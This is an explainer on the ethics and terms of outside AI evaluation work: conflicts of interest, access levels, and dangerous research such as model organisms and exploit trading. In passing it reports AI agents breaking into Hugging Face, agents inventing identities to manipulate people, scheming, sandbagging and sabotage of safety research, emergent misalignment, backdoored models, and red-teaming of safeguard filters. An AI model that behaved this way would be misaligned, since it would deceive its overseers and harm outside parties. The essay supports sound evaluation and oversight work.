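# What Engagements Third-Party AI Evaluators Should Decline, Restrict or Disclose

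## Outside evaluators of AI models and the work they are asked to do

A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests or reviews an AI company's models or safety practices and is not part of that company. The developer is the company that builds the model. An engagement is one agreed piece of work between the two, with its own access, terms and output. Most engagements concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The practice is recent. METR, a nonprofit and one of the best-known evaluators, lists its first model evaluation, on GPT-4 and Claude, under March 2023. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company.

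### Why developers and the public want outside evaluation

A developer that calls its model safe usually cannot publish all the evidence for that claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the private material and publish a reasoned conclusion about it.

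Developers also make mistakes. Staff who test their own company's product may see what they expect to see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" among the benefits of outside testing. A test can overstate a danger, but the more serious mistake is a false negative, where testing misses a dangerous ability.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, adds a third motive. It distinguishes checking the developer's own tests, applying independent methods to the same question, and lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. Lending expertise is useful but does little to check the developer. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) made that complaint about Goodfire, saying it looks like contract work because the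 company will examine the internals of OpenAI's models mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The public wants to learn things a developer might not volunteer. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one METR report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research prompted concern about recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems build more powerful successors by themselves.

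Observers disagree about how much weight an outside evaluator's opinion deserves. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, because bank supervisors have access by law, while a private evaluator relies on an agreement that the developer can decline to renew if it dislikes the result.

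In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that there is yet much to "verify" or "audit". Cotra argues that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, an evaluator's report is closer to an expert opinion than to a certificate.

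### The main evaluators

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks on a computer, are able to do. It describes its purpose as understanding whether developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.
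- Irregular is a security company that assesses how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
- SecureBio works on biological risks and built the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory knowledge about viruses.
- Redwood Research studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are untrustworthy, and reviews developers' safety arguments.
- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that investigates model behaviour and builds open tools for doing so.
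- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and tendencies.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does similar work for the American government.

These organisations depend on developers to different degrees. Buck, a Redwood Research author who posts on the forum LessWrong under that name, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing for Redwood but would not threaten its existence. The same loss would threaten the existence of an evaluator that only tests unreleased models, so such an evaluator will find it harder to refuse bad terms.

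### Kinds of engagement

Buck distinguishes generating new facts from analysing evidence that others have produced. The two require different skills, but people often discuss them as if they were one activity.

Outside evaluators most often generate facts by testing a model's capabilities before release. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during development. The teams examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it deceived its overseers, and how well it could plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity received the model both with and without its safety mitigations, because a model can refuse a task it is able to do. A version with some of its misuse filters switched off is called a reduced-safeguard model. OpenAI's "helpful-only" models go further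 and answer any request, including harmful ones. Several teams could also read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

Evaluators also test what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also tested whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

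Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would, with permission. An evaluator red-teaming a developer's safeguards tries to get past the filters that are supposed to stop misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given the British institute and CAISI several versions of such filters for this purpose, together with design details and lists of known weaknesses. A successful engagement produces working ways past the filters, which are an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

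Reviewing a developer's own risk report is analysis. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are acceptable, and METR has reviewed several. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. They had seen a private version of the report and extensive other data. Two weeks earlier, METR had reviewed another section of the same August 2026 report with much less evidence. For that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and called their work "relatively lightweight". A reader who skipped the opening notes would not know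 how much the evidence behind the two reviews differed.

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the developer and are meant to have access close to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations for its pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks on site from early December 2026, studying whether OpenAI's internal tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. They may use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

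Outside evaluators sometimes investigate incidents. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, two METR staff members and a Redwood Research contractor examined the agents' behavior and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

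Finally, an evaluator can test a released model without the developer's permission. METR did so in 2025 with models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, and marks those entries "No company involvement". CAISI has also evaluated DeepSeek. An uninvited tester has signed no confidentiality agreement with the developer and needs no approval to publish. But the work comes too late to affect the release, and with a closed model the tester has only the access that customers have, with the same filters and usage limits.

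### What each side gives and gets

The developer provides access, usually computing credits, and some of its employees' time. In return, it gets evidence about its product and can say that an outsider has examined it. The evaluator provides its expertise and reputation, and gets to study systems that nobody else outside the company can see, which is very valuable to a research organisation even without payment. OpenAI offers payment to all its assessors, and some decline it. METR takes no payment from developers but uses free access and tokens. Both payment and free access can create a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal tie that could bias an evaluator's judgement or appear to.

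Evaluators normally sign a non-disclosure agreement. Many contracts also let the developer remove information from the evaluator's report (a redaction right), and some let it block publication entirely (a publication veto). These terms determine how much of the evaluator's evidence readers see. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessment that NPR mentioned. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take much of METR's judgement on trust.

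### How much "access" can vary

An evaluator's "access" to a model can mean many things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model is black-box if the evaluator can only send queries and read the output. It is grey-box if the evaluator can also see some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model (train it further on data of the evaluator's choice). It is white-box if the evaluator has full access to the model, including its internal states. The paper combines model access, information and time into three levels.

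| Level | Model | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including reduced-safeguard versions and chain of thought | System prompt, broad account of training topics, statements about internal tests, data on safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and filter responses | Adds detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
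| AL3 | Adds internal states and full access to filters | Adds full internal reports, transcripts and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step-changes, or releases that hinge on the result |

The paper links the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, under which signatories are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't specify what that means in practice, and the paper interprets AL1 as the minimum. Evaluators have often had less than that. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. More of one component of access also does not make up for a lack of another. For instance, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) is very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

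Charnock and colleagues judged AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers in January 2026, and knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so private arrangements may have gone further. The same levels can be used to classify the access that evaluators report. METR (2026), for example, had AL1 access to the model in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists the final model and a "railfree" version (the name suggests that OpenAI had removed guardrails), both through an ordinary programming interface, plus the raw chain of thought.

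The taxonomy covers tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, but some risks fall outside those tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that severe harm could arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. To assess such risks, evaluators need access to people as much as access to the model. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of OpenAI's embedded assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff beyond the approved list.

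### Three decisions and four parties

An evaluator offered work can decline it, accept it with restrictions, or accept it and disclose something about it. It can also combine these choices, for example by turning down one test, accepting another on narrower terms, and telling its readers about both.

Restrictions usually concern what the evaluator may access or act on. Authorization is permission to test a system, given by someone entitled to give it for that system. Its scope is the targets, actions, networks and dates it covers. Evaluators normally run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Testers who act in good faith may seek a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects them from legal action or loss of access.

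Evaluators can disclose the terms of their work as well as its findings. METR opened its GPT-5.6 Sol post by stating that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it. Computer-security researchers developed coordinated disclosure for flaws, in which the researcher first tells whoever can fix the problem, then publishes after a fix or a deadline.

It is harder to say to whom the evaluator owes these duties. The developer has a contract and can fairly expect accuracy and discretion. People whom a test could harm have no such agreement and may not know that the test exists. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one such test, a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which agents invented human identities and used them for social engineering, the manipulation of people to gain information or access. The authorities have an interest wherever the law requires reports,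 and some US state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", the legal term for certain serious AI events. The public relies on the evaluator's reputation when deciding what to believe.

In an invented case, a ten-person evaluator agrees to test an unreleased model's hacking skill in a sandbox. The contract makes everything the model produces confidential, and the model is due for release in nine days. On the third day, an agent reaches a real server outside the scope, belonging to a firm that books appointments for clinics. It finds a flaw there that exposes patients' records.

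The developer asks for silence until its engineers understand what happened, which is reasonable because an early leak could help someone repeat it. But the booking firm needs to know today. A state law may require the developer to file a report, and the evaluator cannot tell whether it has done so. Within a week, customers will also read in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, that an independent organisation tested it. Warning the firm may breach the evaluator's contract and end the access it would need to catch the next problem, while waiting leaves outsiders exposed to a risk they never agreed to. A clause allowing the evaluator to warn any outsider affected by the test would have settled the most urgent of these questions before work began, but not what to do about the system card.

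## Payment, credits and other ties that should rule an evaluator out

An evaluator should check its ties to a developer before negotiating terms, because a good contract won't make a report credible if those ties give readers reason to distrust it. If the whole organisation stands to gain from a particular result, it should decline the work. If only one employee does, that person can step aside. Smaller ties are acceptable if the evaluator discloses them to readers.

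### Pay that depends on the result

Evaluators largely agree that nobody should pay them for a particular answer. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research turns down any work whose pay depends on the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, applies the same rule to embedded evaluators in its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed.

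The rule against tying payment to findings should be read broadly, since few developers would write into a contract that they pay only if the evaluator finds the model safe. A fee due only when the model is released has much the same effect, because an evaluator whose findings delay the release has to wait for its money. So does a final instalment due only once the developer "accepts" the report.

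Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find, are also contingent pay. They are a reasonable way to find flaws because they encourage testers to report problems, and the developer can reproduce each one before paying. But they are a bad way to get an opinion on whether a model is safe, because a tester who finds nothing earns nothing and has no reason to carefully document what they tried.

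### Equity, grants and personal stakes

In its October 2026 announcement on evaluators, Anthropic said that an evaluator needs expertise and independence, meaning that it should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on that company financially or operationally. Equity is easy to judge because a shareholder loses money if the report damages the company. An organisation that owns shares in a developer should therefore sell them or decline the work.

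Grants are a less obvious conflict of interest. Apollo refuses "miscellaneous grants or investments" from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, even though it charges those same organisations fees. The distinction makes sense because a fee pays for a defined piece of work at a price that others can compare with the market. A general grant isn't tied to particular work, so the developer can end it for any reason, and the recipient will worry about which findings might lead it to do so. The rule also covers organisations that Apollo only expects to evaluate, which stops a developer from getting around it by giving the money a year early.

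Apollo's rule is that staff with a financial interest in a developer must recuse themselves from evaluating it. This works for a researcher who still holds shares from an old job, but it works badly for a director who sets salaries and approves every report. In that case, either the director should sell their stake or the organisation should decline the evaluation.

Personal ties other than financial interests also matter. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's standard for evaluators, AEF-1, for omitting recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman gives the hypothetical example of a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with as much equity as he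 gave up. Nobody would trust his report, even though he owns no shares during the evaluation.

People move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an earlier post (Bak-Coleman, 2026), gives the example of Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight and was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A past job does not prove bias, and much of the expertise that evaluators need comes from having worked at a developer. A job offer during the evaluation is much worse than a past job. American law requires an accounting firm to give up an audit if a member of the audit team has moved into one of the client's top financial posts within the past year. Evaluators could adopt a milder rule, under which staff report any job talks with a developer at once and leave the engagement.

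Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that under the independence rules for accountants, METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves from work on Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would count as conflicted. The comparison is fair, but applying the accountants' standard to every friendship would exclude many of the few people able to do the work. Requiring evaluators to recuse themselves when the tie is to a partner, close relative or housemate, and to disclose looser ties, would deal with the worst cases while excluding fewer people.

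### Selling the developer other services

The standard warning about side business with a client comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million for auditing the energy trader Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services, according to Enron's 2001 proxy statement. In November 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by $586 million, and it filed for bankruptcy within a month.

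The work that the second fee paid for mattered as much as the amount. The Powers report (2002), from an inquiry by Enron's own board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships that Enron used to hide debts and losses. Andersen then audited accounts that rested on its own advice. Its partners had seen the risk, and at a meeting in February 2001 they discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They thought its fees might reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. One of Andersen's internal experts had objected to Enron's accounting, and a month after the meeting, Andersen removed that expert from Enron work because Enron had complained.

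Dependence on a client is best measured for the team that signs the report, whatever the size of the firm. Enron's fees came to well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partner in charge of the Enron audit worked on almost nothing else.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 201 bars a firm that audits a public company from selling it any of these services at the same time:

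- bookkeeping and other work on its accounting records or financial statements
- design or installation of financial information systems
- appraisals, valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial services
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions or human resources
- broker, dealer, investment adviser or investment banking services
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit
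- anything else that the accounting oversight board prohibits by regulation

Other services, including tax advice, remain legal if the client's audit committee approves them in advance.

Research from the same period gives only mixed support for the idea that selling clients other services generally corrupts auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services showed more signs of managed earnings. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that such fees did not make auditors less willing to warn that a client might fail. The case for a ban is strongest where the auditor would be checking its own work, which is a problem even if the auditor is honest.

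The same principle applies to AI. Drafting a developer's risk report is like keeping its books, and running its routine internal tests is like doing its internal audit. An evaluator that built a system for monitoring AI agents should not later tell the public that the system works. Advising a developer is still worthwhile, but someone else should judge the work that the adviser helped with.

Anthropic's largest evaluation deal raises the question of whether an evaluator's other business with a developer should rule it out. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic will fund the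 work directly and that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the day Anthropic announced the deal. One of its minimum conditions is that an embedded evaluator have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, and Accenture plainly has such business. It is less clear whether Accenture passes Anthropic's own test. Accenture takes in roughly $70 billion a year and would survive the loss of Anthropic, but Faculty is far smaller, and the Andersen case suggests applying the test to Faculty. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that Claude is unsafe could hurt its sales. The Forum's rule is the better one here, and under it Accenture should have declined the deal or first given up its other business with frontier AI companies.

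### Charging fees or working unpaid

Apollo and METR have opposite policies on ordinary fees. Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate. It wants evaluation to grow into something like the larger, established industries, and regards payment by the developer as an interim arrangement until better mechanisms are ready. There is also a practical case for charging, since developers release models often and charitable funding may not cover testing them all. Unpaid evaluators also subsidise some of the richest companies in the world.

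One objection to fees is that they make the developer the evaluator's client. Apollo's refusal of contingent pay protects a single report, but it cannot remove the hope of being hired again. Anthropic seems to accept this objection. According to Stanciuc, the company would prefer pooled or government funding for evaluators and is paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet.

Reliance on one client makes this worse. The international ethics code for accountants requires extra safeguards once a single listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running, and the firm must normally resign after five years. AI evaluators could hardly meet that limit, because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator with six equal clients and no other income would get about 17% from each. A fee-charging evaluator can still publish what percentage of its income comes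 from each client, and it should be able to say how it would pay its staff if its biggest client left.

METR avoids the problem by taking no payment for its work. It is funded mainly by donations, and it bars gifts made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. This rule may once have been looser. In an undated post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

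A third policy, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, allows money from developers and their employees, including fees for evaluations, as long as Transluce discloses it and the funder gets no editorial control. Transluce had done no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, but in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, as unrestricted donations. Its openness is admirable, and the donors may well have wanted tougher scrutiny of their employers. Still, employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and 32% is more than twice the accountants' threshold for a single client. METR's stricter rule looks affordable, at least for a famous evaluator, since METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

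Donors can also create problems. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donors can also push evaluators to overstate risks. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into preventing AI catastrophe. An evaluator whose donors fear AI and whose access depends on AI companies faces pressure both to overstate and to understate risks, and there is no reason to expect the two pressures to cancel out.

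Evaluators who work unpaid also still depend on companies for access. METR took no money from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in, but it wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. METR said these concerns affected "judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

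METR's policy is safer than Apollo's because it removes the pressure that comes from being paid by clients, while Apollo's only limits it. Both policies leave evaluators open to pressure over access. Apollo's policy is good enough for an evaluator that cannot raise donations, provided that the evaluator has several clients and publishes what each one pays.

### Free model credits

The free credits that developers supply can be worth a lot. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation alone. METR (2026) also disclosed that thieves stole an access key for public models in March 2026. *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the thieves used the key for three weeks and spent $600,000 in credits that a developer had supplied free.

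These are list prices. Serving the queries may cost the developer much less, so credits let it confer a large benefit cheaply.

Whether credits compromise an evaluator depends on what it uses them for. Credits used to test the developer's own model are an expense of the engagement, and they leave the evaluator with nothing it can keep. But METR uses free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, and Barnes wrote that several labs provided free research access even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. Such access is closer to a grant. Apollo's ban on separate grants would cover it if Apollo counts gifts in kind. Relying on such access also comes close to the "operational" dependence that Anthropic's criteria rule out.

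METR could address this fairly cheaply, since the $400,000 is less than 1% of what it raised in those six months. An evaluator with that much funding could pay the ordinary price for the tokens it uses in research on public models, and take free credits only for the evaluation itself and for models that nobody can buy. Smaller groups may not be able to afford this. They should report the value of the credits, which developer gave them, and whether they used any for work other than the evaluation.

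### When Epoch AI could not name its funder

In November 2024, the nonprofit research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing how well AI models reason. Dozens of mathematicians wrote problems for it. The first versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. That day Epoch added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

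Most people learned of the arrangement in January 2025, after someone complained on LessWrong that contributors had not known about it. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was providing money, and it had not named the lab. It had also given the mathematicians strict instructions to keep the problems from leaking, while OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems.

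Epoch then published the main terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch said it would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them so it could check for itself whether a model's score was real. It also promised to tell future contributors at the outset who was paying and who would see their work. Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists gifts of $70,000 or more, including a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025.

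When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The gap does not show that anyone cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have used more computing power. But readers who learned about the funding only after the impressive score had good reason to wonder, and Epoch had no written promise that would settle the matter.

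OpenAI's money didn't have to rule Epoch out. If Epoch had named its funder in November and explained to contributors who would see their problems, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have decided how much to discount OpenAI's score. An evaluator should therefore refuse money from any funder it is not allowed to name.

### Which ties call for which response

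| Tie | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the findings, on the model's release or on the developer accepting the report | Decline | The evaluator loses money by reporting a problem |
| Equity in the developer, or ownership or control by it | Decline | The evaluator shares the developer's gains and losses |
| A separate grant or investment from the developer, including credits for unrelated research that the evaluator could buy | Decline | The developer can withdraw a benefit that is tied to no agreed work |
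| Donations from the developer's employees | Decline | The donors often own shares in the company |
| Other significant business with the developer | Decline | A harsh report puts the other income at risk |
| The evaluator built, wrote or ran what it would now judge | Decline | It would be checking its own work |
| A funder that the evaluator may not name | Decline | Readers and contributors cannot allow for a tie they do not know about |
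| One client without which the team could not pay its staff | Decline | The team cannot afford to lose the client |
| An employee, partner or close relative with shares in the developer | Recuse | Colleagues can do the work, unless the conflicted person runs the organisation |
| An employee in job talks with the developer, or who left it within the past year | Recuse | The person may want to please a future employer or protect recent work |
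| A fixed fee at the market rate | Accept but disclose | The fee is the same whatever the finding, but the evaluator may want repeat work |
| Credits used only for the evaluation | Accept but disclose | They cover a cost and leave the evaluator with nothing to keep |
| Donors who have invested in the developer | Accept but disclose | The influence is indirect, and refusing all such donors could leave too little money |
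| Friendships, older jobs and shared offices | Accept but disclose | The field is too small to exclude everyone who has them |

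## Work to refuse because of what it would produce or how it would be used

An evaluator with no financial stake in a developer may still have good reason to decline work from it. The work might create something dangerous or give the client a weapon. The developer might use the results to mislead people, or the evaluator might be unable to protect what the developer wants to lend it. Better terms can often fix a misleading description or weak security, but they rarely help when what the work would produce is dangerous.

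### Training a model to be dangerous

Apollo Research wrote in November 2025 that it "never will actively train AI models for catastrophically dangerous behavior". It also has a more flexible rule, which is to run an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms.

The absolute rule seems to conflict with a respectable kind of safety research, in which researchers deliberately build flawed models. They call these model organisms, after the flies and mice that biologists study. *Scheming AIs* (2023) explains that researchers can produce one part of the problem in an artificial setting instead of waiting for a fully scheming model to appear, then repeat the experiment with less and less deliberate steering. Showing that a model is merely capable of bad behaviour is weak evidence of danger. The evidence is stronger if the behaviour appears after ordinary training, and stronger still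 if it appears after training designed to discourage it.

Many model organisms are harmless. For example, the 2026 paper *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes training a model only on examples in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it, then testing whether the model also confirms wrong answers. If someone stole that model, they would have a chatbot that agrees with people too readily.

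An evaluator should ask what someone could do with the finished model if it leaked. A bad disposition matters much more in a model that can cause serious harm. An evaluator should refuse to train a frontier model to help people make pathogens or to competently sabotage its overseers, even for research.

Deciding whether to refuse is harder when nobody can predict what the training will produce. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the narrow task of writing insecure code. The model began giving malicious advice on unrelated topics and asserting that AI should enslave humans. Its rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20%. An evaluator therefore can't judge how dangerous a model organism will be from the training data alone. The experiment was still worth doing, because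 GPT-4o was too weak to cause a catastrophe and developers needed to know that narrow training can have such broad effects. The same experiment on a much more capable model would need a stronger justification.

The benefits of these experiments are also uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute has trained models with backdoors, and others that hide an ability until the user supplies a password. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that such models probably engage in little real deception, because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more than what it believes. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A crude model organism is safe but may reveal little about real scheming, and making it realistic enough to be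 more informative also makes it more dangerous.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the borderline case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that some evaluators may get fine-tuning access to train a model specifically for dangerous capabilities. Without such training, they might underestimate what someone determined to misuse the model could get from it. METR's team could not fine-tune GPT-4 when it tested the model in early 2023, and OpenAI's system card said the team would need to do so before anyone could reliably judge some of the risks.

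Apollo's rule, read literally, would forbid an evaluator to do this training for the most dangerous capabilities. One compromise is for the evaluator to specify the method and check the results, while the developer trains the model on its own computers and then deletes the trained version. The evaluator adds little danger this way, because the developer already has the model and could train it like this at any time. The evaluator would add much more danger by keeping a second copy. Critics could still fairly call this arrangement outsourcing.

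### Building a weapon for the client

Some clients want an attack tool and care little about measurement. Computer-security firms have faced this problem for years in the trade in exploits, which are working methods of breaking into a system through a software flaw. The most valuable exploits, called zero-days, use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

In July 2015, hackers released about 400 gigabytes of emails and documents from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company. The Intercept (2015) reported that the company had sold its surveillance software to government agencies in ten countries with dubious human rights records, including Ethiopia, Bahrain and Sudan. Hacking Team's public policy was to investigate alleged abuses. When researchers found traces of its spyware on the computers of Ethiopian journalists in Virginia, the company suspended the Ethiopian account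 and asked the client for an explanation. One executive favoured closing the account but noted that "700k is a relevant sum". The company reinstated the licence and offered the client more training.

Legal advice did not prevent sales like these. A law firm advising Hacking Team found no set restrictions on exporting its spyware to Bahrain, although the firm noted that the European Union and human rights groups had observed violations of free expression there. An evaluator that asks only whether a job is legal would have accepted Bahrain as a client.

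Netragard, one of Hacking Team's suppliers, was more like an AI evaluator, since it mainly tested its clients' security and brokered exploits on the side. It claimed to sell exploits only to buyers based in the United States. But Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, showed from the leaked emails that Netragard knowingly dealt with Hacking Team, an Italian company, through an American proxy, and that Hacking Team bought an Adobe Reader exploit for $80,500. In March 2015, Netragard's head, Adriel Desautels, told Hacking Team that "we do understand who your customers are".

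After the leak, Netragard shut down the brokerage. Netragard's *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* says the firm had not known about the customers with records of abuse and could not sufficiently vet new buyers. In eWEEK's *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*, Desautels added that Netragard could not rely on its contracts. The claim of ignorance is weak. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in late 2012 that governments used Hacking Team's software against activists, and Netragard began working with the company about a year later. The point about contracts is more convincing, because once a buyer has a working exploit, the seller has almost no way to check how it is used.

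The leak also gave attack tools to people who had never bought them. Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* reports that one of the leaked zero-days soon appeared in exploit kits, ready-made packages that criminals use to infect computers. An evaluator that builds a good attack tool therefore has to consider what thieves could do with it, as well as what its client could do.

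Governments had already tried to restrict this trade, and their first attempt also restricted defenders. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the products used to generate, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

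*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) objected that defensive software uses the same techniques as intrusion software. For example, programmers use Detours, a Microsoft library, to monitor and patch software by changing how it runs. The paper proposed controlling software that sends people's data elsewhere without informed permission, because surveillance depends on this. EFF, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint about the American plan to implement the controls. It argued that researchers use the same tools to prove that a flaw is real and to build an exploit for sale, and that only the price distinguishes the two.

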